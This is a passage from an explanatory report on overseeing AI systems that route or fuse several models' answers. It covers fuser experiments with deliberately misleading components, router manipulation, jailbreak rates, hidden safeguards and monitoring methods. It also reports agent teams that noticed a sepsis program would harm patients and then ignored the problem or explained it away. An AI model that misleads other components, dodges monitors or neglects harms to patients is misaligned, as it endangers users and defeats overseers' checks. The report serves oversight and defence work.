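Honest components can quote the lines that contradict a false claim if they have the whole passage, but if each has only a part, they may not have those lines, and the fuser can't check the passage either. Suppose one of the pharmacy's models gets the customer's prescriptions, another her kidney tests and a third her message. If the second falsely reports that her kidneys are healthy, the other two have no evidence against it.

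Misleading components were less effective when they saw the honest answers. With the whole passage available, three opposers in the second layer lowered the Llama fuser's accuracy to 9.0% without reading honest answers from the first layer, but only to 64.2% after reading them. Wolf and colleagues think the honest answers made it harder for the opposers to write misleading ones.

Errors in the first layer also spread to the second. Three opposers in the first layer lowered accuracy to 23.2%, even though all three second-layer components had the passage and the right answer. Their instructions were to take the earlier explanations into account, which probably led them to pass on some of the false arguments.

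The misleading component swayed larger fusers less on the reading questions, but not clearly less on AlpacaEval. This table compares Llama fusers of three sizes. The components had the whole passage in the reading test, and the misleading component in the AlpacaEval test was Mixtral.

| Fuser | Reading: all honest | Reading: one misleading | AlpacaEval: all honest | AlpacaEval: one misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
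| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% | 44.3% | 38.1% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 45.0% |

Wolf and colleagues link the reading result to research suggesting that larger models are generally harder to deceive. A larger model may be better at noticing which explanation fits the question and the other explanations. Most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. When all six components were opposers, every fuser's accuracy fell to between 4% and 8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On AlpacaEval, the two larger fusers each lost about 4.5 points and the smallest lost 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

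### Filtering out the odd answer

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that don't require knowing the right answers. The first, inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, runs the fuser on every subset of the three second-layer outputs and takes a majority vote among the results. The other three use embeddings to sort texts into two groups by similarity. One sorts the second-layer outputs and passes only the larger group to the fuser. Another passes all the outputs to the fuser but labels each with its group. The last runs the fuser on every subset, sorts the resulting answers, and gives the larger group back to the fuser.

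| | Reading, worst case | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Tell the fuser the groups | 55% | not tested |
| Vote over subsets | 61% | not applicable |
| Sort the fuser's answers | 80% | 50.1% |
| Drop the smaller group of outputs | 82% | 50.2% |
| All components honest | 92% | 49.2% |

Voting over subsets helped less than sorting because the misleading output appears in four of the seven non-empty subsets of three outputs, and so in most of the fuser's runs. Dropping the smaller group did best, and it takes little compute because the fuser runs only once. Its score was fairly close to the 89.4% that the system reached when the researchers removed the misleading component themselves.

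These defences treat the odd answer as the bad one. Like the penalty on unfamiliar outputs, the filter would probably discount a kidney warning that only one of the pharmacy's models gave. This is more likely when information is split among the components. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier precisely because it saw something the others did not. The filter would also fail if two of the three second-layer components were misleading in similar ways. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences against only one misleading component.

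### Newer models and trained arbiters

No one appears to have directly replicated these experiments with current models, or published a test of how a misleading component affects a trained fuser. The original results may not carry over, because the models date from 2024 and training might make a fuser more or less resistant. Honest components in a real product would also have to work out the answers themselves, which could make them easier to contradict.

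The closest test with current models is a chain with a single source of information. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave five prompted fusers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, a report from one worker model that another model had tried to mislead. When the worker had accepted the error, the fusers repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. This isn't surprising, because they had no other evidence. Wolf and colleagues' fuser, by contrast, also had two honest outputs. When the fusers could also see the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases. Access to the passage might have prevented much of the damage in the reading test, but it would help less on open-ended requests, where there may be no single source to check.

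Experiments on groups without an arbiter give conflicting results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one faulty or strategic agent was enough to stop a group from reliably agreeing on a number. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), one saboteur only slightly worsened teams' rankings of items for survival on the Moon or at sea. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since one agent can easily prevent agreement, while one bad ranking changes a compromise only a little. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* suggests that discussion dilutes any unusual contribution, which would also explain why the teams made poor use of their experts.

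The nearest test of a trained arbiter is *Agent Q-Mix*, in which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to decide how agents communicate, for instance whether an agent works alone, sends its answer to everyone or checks it with one partner. They report that the resulting system tolerates an agent's failure better than existing methods do. Learning how agents should communicate may therefore limit the damage from a bad component, but a failing agent is not necessarily misleading, and unlike a fuser, this policy does not write the final answer.

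Routers face a different threat. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that malicious users, or attackers who intercept other people's requests, can manipulate a router into choosing a more expensive, weaker or less safe model.

Developers have trained fusers on honest attempts rather than misleading ones. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a fuser that takes ordinary samples from a language model as inputs and earns a reward whenever its final answer is correct. If such a fuser learns to recognise a correct minority, it could choose one honest component's answer over that of two mistaken ones, but it could also become more likely to accept the answer of a single misleading component that gives a good argument. Developers could add misleading outputs to the training data, though the fuser might then learn to reject only the kinds of false argument that the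 developers had thought of.

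## What can overseers no longer see once an arbiter is in place?

An overseer who suspects that a component is misleading or getting worse will usually check the system's records first. An arbiter changes what those records contain, can keep the overall failure rate steady while a component deteriorates, and adds another possible cause when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had public problems of this kind.

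### A router's records omit the other answers

Suppose the pharmacy's router sends the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril to the small model. The log then contains the question, the model's name and the answer "yes". It doesn't show that the two larger models would have given the kidney warning, because neither ran. A pharmacist who later finds the mistake can't tell from the log whether the router chose badly or all three models share the error.

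The remedy depends on whether the router chose wrongly or the components shared an error, because a better router can't fix a shared error. Suppose the earlier components A and B fail on 4% and 10% of requests, and the whole system fails on 5%. The log doesn't show how often A and B fail together. The router is choosing wrongly on 36% of the contested requests if they never do, but on only 17% if B fails whenever A does.

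A log can also make the better component look worse. For example, an expensive model might be better than a cheaper one at both easy and hard questions, but have a lower overall score because the router sends it most of the hard ones.

| | Small model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy questions | 98% | 99% |
| Success rate on hard questions | 60% | 85% |
| Easy questions received | 720 | 80 |
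| Hard questions received | 20 | 180 |
| Success rate in the log | 97% | 89% |

A manager who trusted the last row might send everything to the small model. Failures would then rise from about 50 to 96 per 1,000 questions.

Comparing the models on questions of similar difficulty would avoid this mistake, but that requires hard questions that the small model answered, and the log has only 20. If a router sent every hard question to the expensive model, its log would have none, unless the operator assigned a few requests at random.

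Selectors and fusers need several outputs for every request, so the operator can store them all. The pharmacist could then see that two models gave the warning and that the selector chose neither. If the operator keeps only the final answer, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, the pharmacist learns no more than she would from a router's log.

### A good router can hide a failing component

Suppose A and B each fail on 5% of requests and handle half the traffic each. After an update, B starts failing on 40%. The router learns this from user feedback and cuts B's share to 2%. The overall failure rate is now 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40%, or 5.7%.

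| B's share of requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 5.7% |
| 100% (A is unavailable) | 40% |

The decline is hard to notice because the router has worked well here. A router that did not learn from use would have kept B's share at 50%, and the operator would soon have received complaints about a 22.5% failure rate.

Someone who checked only the overall failure rate would need about 3,900 answers before a rise from 5% to 5.7% exceeded twice the standard error, a common allowance for chance. A pharmacist who read 100 answers a week would need nine months. Someone who checked B's answers separately would find the problem much sooner, since 40 of them would contain about 16 failures instead of two. But a random sample of 100 answers would include only about two from B.

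B's falling share is also a warning sign for anyone who monitors it. It isn't conclusive, because a router that weighs cost might also cut a component's share after a price rise. It may also matter which requests B still gets. If its 2% consists of all the questions about drug interactions, 40% of customers who ask them get a bad answer.

When A becomes unavailable, B has to handle everything, and two in five answers fail. If A is unavailable 1% of the time, the average failure rate over the year is still only about 6%. Important components do disappear at short notice. For example, Anthropic suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, days after launching it, and later restored access.

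Components can also get worse by accident. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a January 10 change that reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at some settings. The change unintentionally reduced it at the "Extended" setting too, and OpenAI restored that setting on February 4. Users had chosen the setting themselves. If a router had been moving their requests elsewhere as quality fell, the error might have lasted longer than 25 days.

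### Which component caused the failure?

When a request handled by several components goes wrong, the overseer has to find out which component failed. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. *RecordRoute* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, cites more than a dozen works on it.

The first difficulty is that a failure may become visible long after the step that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step where a failure becomes observable, such as a wrong final answer, from the decisive step that led to it. A step is decisive if the task would have succeeded had that step been corrected and the work continued from there. The same failure may have several decisive steps, taken by different components.

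Suppose a customer with kidney disease asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take ibuprofen:

1. The first model looks up her record and wrongly reports that her kidneys are healthy.
2. The second model relies on this report and writes that she can take it.
3. The third model, whose task is to check the answer against the record, approves it without opening the record.

Correcting either the first or the third step would have prevented the failure, and researchers' definitions differ on which to blame. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, which is the false report in step 1. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. That is step 3, because the third model could still have caught the error after step 1. The pharmacy should probably fix both models, but a tool that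 blames a single step would identify only one of them.

Researchers usually score attribution methods on transcripts in which someone has already marked the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two measures. *Step accuracy* is how often the method finds the exact step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it names the right component, even if it picks the wrong step by that component. If three components take ten steps each, random guessing would name the right component 33% of the time and the right step 3% of the time. An agent accuracy of 50% would therefore be much less impressive than a step accuracy of 50%, and the overseer would often still have ten steps to read to find the mistake.

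Many methods ask a language model to read the transcript and find the mistake. *DCFA* argues that these methods are often shallow and do worse on long transcripts, where an overseer most needs help. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had a reason to emphasise these weaknesses. The diagnosing model could also make the same error as the components and so miss it.

These definitions also tend to leave out the arbiter. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* formally models a system in which a selection mechanism picks the component that acts at each step, and the record lists that component's name, input and output. The method then attributes a failure to the component that acted at the failure step. If the pharmacy's router sends a difficult question to the small model and the small model fails, it attributes the failure to that model, although sending the question elsewhere would also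 have prevented it. An operator can avoid this by recording the router's choice as a separate step. Even then, someone has to find out what the other models would have answered before blaming the router.

### The case of OpenAI's GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the system's safety and abilities, the router's choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models handled their remaining requests.

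OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals depend on users recognising a bad answer. A customer who received a confident "yes" about ibuprofen would have no reason to switch models. Continuous training also means the router could change from one week to the next, so a test result might soon be out of date.

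The card covers mainly the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI tested separately. They differed considerably on some tests.

| | Reasoning model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts about violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
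| Hallucination rate on short factual questions, without web access | 40% | 47% |

A jailbreak prompt is one written to get around a model's safety training. If the router sent a fraction *m* of the jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime to the fast model, the system would give unsafe answers to 0.5 + 6.1*m* percent of them. That is 1.1% if *m* is 0.1 and 6.0% if *m* is 0.9. The card doesn't report *m* for these or any other prompts, so readers can't calculate the product's rate of unsafe answers from the two models' results.

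The card contains no separate test of the router. OpenAI had outside testers examine the whole system in the finished product, and some of those conversations may well have gone through the router. But the card has no figures on how often the router chose the better model, or on whether an attacker could steer it towards the weaker one.

The router's choice may also have affected which safeguards applied. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor for dangerous biological content, in which a quick classifier picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model then checks them. The card states that this monitor covered all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini version, but doesn't mention the fast model. OpenAI may have judged the fast model too weak to need it. An overseer would still have needed the router's records to work out how much of ChatGPT's traffic the monitor screened.

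OpenAI also sold a version called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which ran the reasoning model with extra parallel computation. The company treated the reasoning model's safety results as "strong proxies" for this version and did not repeat the tests, except those for biology. It repeated those because parallel computation can improve performance and the model was already near OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

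That exception shows why the proxy needed checking. The card doesn't explain how the system turned parallel work into one answer, but suppose it drew eight independent attempts and picked one. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, at least one of the eight would be unsafe 3.9% of the time. A selector that always avoided unsafe attempts would bring the rate of unsafe answers close to zero, and one that always picked them would raise it to 3.9%. OpenAI's selection method may have made answers safer, but the single model's 0.5% result can't establish that because it is compatible with both extremes.

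Within days of GPT-5's launch, users complained that it was worse than expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router, an automatic switcher, had made it perform much worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). To users, the router's fault had looked like a fault in the model. Altman promised better switching and a clearer display of which model was active.

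The Decoder reported that some users instead suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models. They couldn't test this, because a cost-saving choice and an honest misjudgment of difficulty look the same from outside. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4 had used routing too.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, which moved sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them carefully. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That disclosure helps only users who think to ask. On October 3, OpenAI began sending messages that showed signs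 of acute distress to an updated fast model, which it said now handled them as well as the reasoning model. A researcher who compared ChatGPT's replies to such messages in September and October could have been comparing different models without knowing it.

### Why OpenAI removed most of the routing

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They got the fast model by default but could still select the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice".

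The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, adds that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. The router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. It had also reportedly reduced the number of daily users, perhaps because reasoning models take longer to answer.

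Those figures show how much a router can change a product even if every component stays the same. Removing the router made the system easier to understand, since free users now knew which model would normally answer. But some people with difficult questions probably got worse answers. Outsiders would have had trouble measuring this effect because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. If free users' answers got better or worse, the cause could have been the new models, the missing router or both.

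Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching until September 14, 2026, when OpenAI retired it for them too. According to the company's notes, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes. These users therefore can't replace the remaining routing with their own choice of model, and it handles conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

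Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with routing designed to prevent misuse. Classifiers screened requests for signs of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

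The average is a poor guide to any particular customer's experience. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. If the classifiers treated questions about medicines as biology, a pharmacy that had chosen Fable 5 would have received many of its most important answers from Opus 4.8.

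Anthropic published more about its classifiers than OpenAI had about its router. In a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, testers found no universal way to evade the classifiers in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also specifies which tests used the model with its safeguards and which used it without them. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, as one would expect if the classifiers were sending those tasks to Opus 4.8.

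### The safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention that Fable 5 also had safeguards against a fourth use, developing frontier language models. These safeguards targeted work such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned that its model could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and so speed up AI development as a whole.

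Anthropic rewrote its description of these safeguards two days after the launch. The most detailed account of the original comes from jc-aiwiki, a personal website that summarises the first version of the system card. According to this summary, flagged requests led to no fallback and no notice. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited its ability in one or more of these ways:

- changing the prompt that the model received
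- adding *steering vectors*, which are sets of numbers that shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card's list of changes is consistent with the summary and confirms that Anthropic replaced the initial safeguards, which worked differently, with a fallback to an Opus model.

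Hidden changes of this kind are harder to discover than ordinary routing. Fable 5 produced every answer, but its name no longer identified one consistent component. An overseer with a complete and accurate log of which model answered each request would therefore have missed the difference.

Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer (2026), though the article wrongly describes the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation. Suppose a researcher tests Fable 5 on 100 programming tasks, 30 of which involve training language models. The normal model would solve 70% of either kind of task, but the weakened model handles those 30 and solves only 40% of them. The researcher would measure 61% instead of 70% and might conclude that Fable 5 was a weaker programmer than it was, even though the effect on Anthropic's total traffic would be negligible.

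Anthropic admitted that it had made the wrong choice but defended its reasons. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it to find its limits. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly with "very few false positives". The company apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

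The new arrangement may cause more false alarms, because a safeguard that has to withstand probing may need to cover more requests. When the target is rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose three in every 10,000 requests involve frontier model development, and a classifier catches all three. If it also flags one in 100,000 of the other requests, about 97% of its flags are correct. If it flags one in 1,000, there are about ten false alarms for every three correct flags. Anthropic's statement gives no figure for the increase.

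A user who sees a false alarm can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaint to improve the classifier. With the invisible version, users who got weaker answers by mistake had no way of knowing, so they couldn't have challenged the claim that there were very few of them. The lack of complaints could also have made the safeguard look more precise than it was.

Visible fallbacks can still confuse people who test models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. Through the programming interface, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. The same test could therefore produce different scores depending on how someone ran it, and an evaluator who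 overlooked the log entries would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Later versions can raise similar problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, also describes extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards that its twin, Mythos 5.1, does not fully share.

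## Which checks make an arbitrated system easier to oversee?

An operator can recover much of the information that an arbiter obscures, but only by taking steps the system would not take on its own. One of the simplest is to occasionally override the arbiter's choice of component and examine the result.

### Random test traffic

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 10,000 requests a week. The operator picks 100 of them at random and sends them to component B, whatever the router would have done. A pharmacist grades the 100 answers and finds that 12 are wrong. B's estimated failure rate is 12%, with a standard error of

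√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 18%. B's ordinary log can't give this estimate, because the router chose the requests in it. The random 100 have roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions as the traffic as a whole. The method relies only on ordinary sampling theory, so it works even if nobody understands how the router chooses.

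Routing some questions at random would quickly expose the component whose failure rate rose from 5% to 40% while a good router cut its share of questions to 2%. The pharmacist would find about 40 bad answers in the first week's test, instead of waiting nine months for a clear change in the overall failure rate. However, about 34 customers would get a bad answer that the router would have prevented.

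The operator can avoid that harm by running B in the background while the customer gets the answer from the component the router chose. Running every component this way would also show how often they fail on the same request, and so whether the router or the components need fixing. This adds little computation if it covers only one request in 100. The method works less well for long conversations, where the customer's next message depends on the answer she saw, and for actions such as stopping a prescription, which the operator could only simulate.

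Rare failures are harder to detect. If B fails on one request in 1,000, a test of 100 requests will show no failures 90% of the time. Even at a failure rate of 3%, about one such test in 20 would show none. At the lower rate, the operator would need 10,000 test requests to expect ten failures. Testing 100 a week would take almost two years, and a pharmacist would have to grade them all. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to testing life-critical software. If each failure could injure someone, random live traffic is also the wrong way to look for them, and background runs or invented test cases are safer.

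The operator can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing some kinds of request more often. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 requests are about drug interactions, so a random 100 would include only about two. The operator instead tests 50 interaction questions and 50 others, and B fails on 10 of the interaction questions (20%) and 2 of the others (4%). Weighting these rates by their shares of the traffic gives an overall failure rate of 4.3%. An overseer who didn't know how the operator had picked the questions would report 12%, because B failed on 12 of the 100 tests.

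### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Random tests measure how often a system fails but do little for customers whose requests aren't tested. To help those customers, the system could recognise doubtful cases and refer them to a person. Developers can train another small model to do this, an approach researchers call *learned rejection*.

Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, applied the idea to groups of three or five neural networks that diagnose medical scans. Their method has four steps:

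1. Average the networks' probabilities for each possible diagnosis and predict the most probable one.
2. Record two numbers, the highest average probability and the entropy of the averages, which is greatest when all diagnoses are equally probable.
3. Using scans that the diagnostic networks did not train on, train a small extra network to predict from these two numbers whether the diagnosis is wrong.
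4. Refer a scan to a doctor if the predicted chance of an error is above a threshold. The researchers aimed to refer about 5% of scans and get 99% of the rest right.

They compared learned rejection with a standard ensemble that refers the scans it is least confident about. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted scans, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Across 12 datasets, learned rejection lowered this measure by an average of 68.2%. The next table shows the results at the thresholds they chose, for groups of five networks on six of the datasets.

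| | Standard: referred | Standard: accuracy on the rest | Learned: referred | Learned: accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, X-ray | 9.5% | 99.7% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| COVID-19, CT | 7.8% | 98.8% | 4.3% | 98.9% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage, CT | 4.6% | 94.8% | 7.4% | 95.4% |
| Head haemorrhage, CT | 16.7% | 92.0% | 6.7% | 92.9% |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 3.3% | 99.7% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Brain cancer, MRI | 7.1% | 100% | 6.0% | 100% |

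In these tests, learned rejection mostly reduced doctors' workload. It referred fewer scans than the standard method on five of the six datasets, but the two methods let through almost the same number of errors. The percentages for head haemorrhage fit a test of only 30 scans, in which the standard method referred five to a doctor and got two of the other 25 wrong, while the learned one referred two and got two of the other 28 wrong.

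Nguyen Hong and colleagues call their second number "disagreement", but it doesn't measure disagreement directly. If one network gives haemorrhage a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%, so the extra network can't distinguish the two cases. The study therefore supports training a model to decide when to refer a case, but it is weak evidence that disagreement is the right signal. The researchers also warn that distribution shift can harm the results, which is a problem for any check that learns from past mistakes.

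A selector or fuser could check for disagreement, because it has several outputs to compare. For example, it could refer the ibuprofen question to a pharmacist if one model gave the kidney warning and two didn't. A router would need to run at least one more component to make this comparison. The check finds nothing when all the components give the same wrong answer, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did.

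Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

rate at which both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time, so disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, about the value measured in one test, that overlap rises to 2.3% and disagreement exposes only 53%. The observed proportion was lower still, at around 40%.

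### Finding errors that the components share

Some shared errors leave a trace that an overseer can detect without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues look for it with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true:

1. Pair a claim such as "ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril" with its complement, "ibuprofen is not safe to take with lisinopril".
2. Ask two models about each claim separately.
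3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims.

Every pair counted in step 3 proves a shared error, because one of the claims must be false and both models accepted it. The count is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors.

The check misses what Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The check proves those six shared errors and misses the other four. If the pharmacy's models consistently classify ibuprofen as safe with lisinopril, the check finds no error.

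When two models agree, an overseer cannot tell from their verdicts alone whether they are right or share an error. Suppose both accept claim X and reject its complement. These verdicts would be the same whether the models were right about X or shared an error, so no further analysis of them can settle the question. The overseer needs evidence from another source, such as a pharmacist if X is about a drug.

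Gorbett and colleagues tried the check on 15 open models and four datasets. It found 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because the models said yes too readily, which made contradictions common. After a correction for this, the check found 30% to 78%. They also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. Because the probes had learned from both claims in each pair, they rarely contradicted themselves, and the check found only 5% to 77% of their shared errors.

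A high count of contradictions is therefore a clear warning, but a low count is not reassuring, because developers who train their components to avoid contradictions could bring it close to zero without making the components any more accurate. Careless wording can also cause false alarms. For example, "ibuprofen is safe for most people on lisinopril" and "ibuprofen is dangerous for some people on lisinopril" could both be true, so accepting both is not a contradiction.

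In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families did not reliably reduce the proportion of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the proportion fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another, the proportion rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator should measure the overlap for the models it plans to use.

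An overseer can also look for shared errors by reading some of the answers on which the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank these answers by how likely they were to be wrong, again using the models' internal activity. Among the top-ranked 10%, between 31% and 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample.

However, the detector did much worse on datasets it had not been trained on. In 67 of 428 such tests, its ranking was worse than chance. Ranking answers by the probes' uncertainty required no extra labels and worked better than the transferred detector. In one test, 23% of the top-ranked answers were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. Both methods need access to the models' internal activity, which companies that sell closed models rarely give their customers. Even with that access, the pharmacist should read some answers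 at random, because a ranked sample can't be used to estimate how common the errors are overall.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole

A system may also fail because each part does its own job and nobody checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with groups of AI agents, all running the same Claude model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals:

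- catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, because a missed case is fatal
- keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500

Nobody could meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 27 of those would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

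The team's programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two less capable models. The pattern changed in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, would therefore have predicted these teams' behavior poorly.

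To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, and those that noticed a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

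Averaged over the models, a single agent's detection rate for sepsis cases was 24.1 points higher than a team's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap was 3.9 points, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap. The model that assessed the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. The link was also much weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

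Changing how the team worked gives more direct evidence. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One agent as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |
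| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The *safety lead* was one of the eight programming agents. It was responsible for the finished system and was allowed to change any part of it. The written specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably helped by making each of them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. Authority to fix the whole system may matter more than additional opinions about its parts, though in the news task a safety lead without a written specification helped only with some models.

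These agents divided a task between them, whereas routers and selectors choose between complete answers. Of the arbiters described earlier, Fugu-Ultra's planner is the closest match because it gives subtasks to different components. But the people behind any arbitrated system could leave a similar gap if the model vendors test their models and the router's developer tests the router, but nobody checks whether the assistant gives customers the kidney warning. The pharmacy could give that job to its head pharmacist, along with the power to overrule the router or remove a model from the pool. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only AI safety leads, so it is not known whether a human lead would work as well.

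### Testing the whole system and recording its choices

The head pharmacist would need to test the whole assistant as well as its models, since a router can use good models badly and a good overall failure rate can hide a failing model. One practical method is to run a fixed set of questions through the finished assistant every week and whenever a vendor changes a model. The questions should be new to the router and its components and include plenty of rare but dangerous ones, with separate results for each kind. The operator should compare the results with those of a single model chosen beforehand on other data. The same test can show whether a remedy such as softer selection helps. It covers only the questions someone thought to include, so the operator also needs samples of real traffic.

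To trace a failure, the overseer also needs a record of how the system reached its answer. For each request, a useful log would contain:

- the component that answered, with its exact version and settings
- the arbiter's version, and its score for each option
- any outputs that the arbiter rejected
- any fallback to another model, and whether the request was a random test

With these details, the pharmacist could ask the other two models the ibuprofen question and see whether they would have given the warning. This only works while the vendors still offer the same versions, so the operator should rerun suspicious requests promptly. A log also can't reveal changes that a vendor conceals, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's first safeguards against frontier AI development. Manheim and Homewood add that auditing a log helps only if the auditor can use it to work out what happened.

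### What EU law requires

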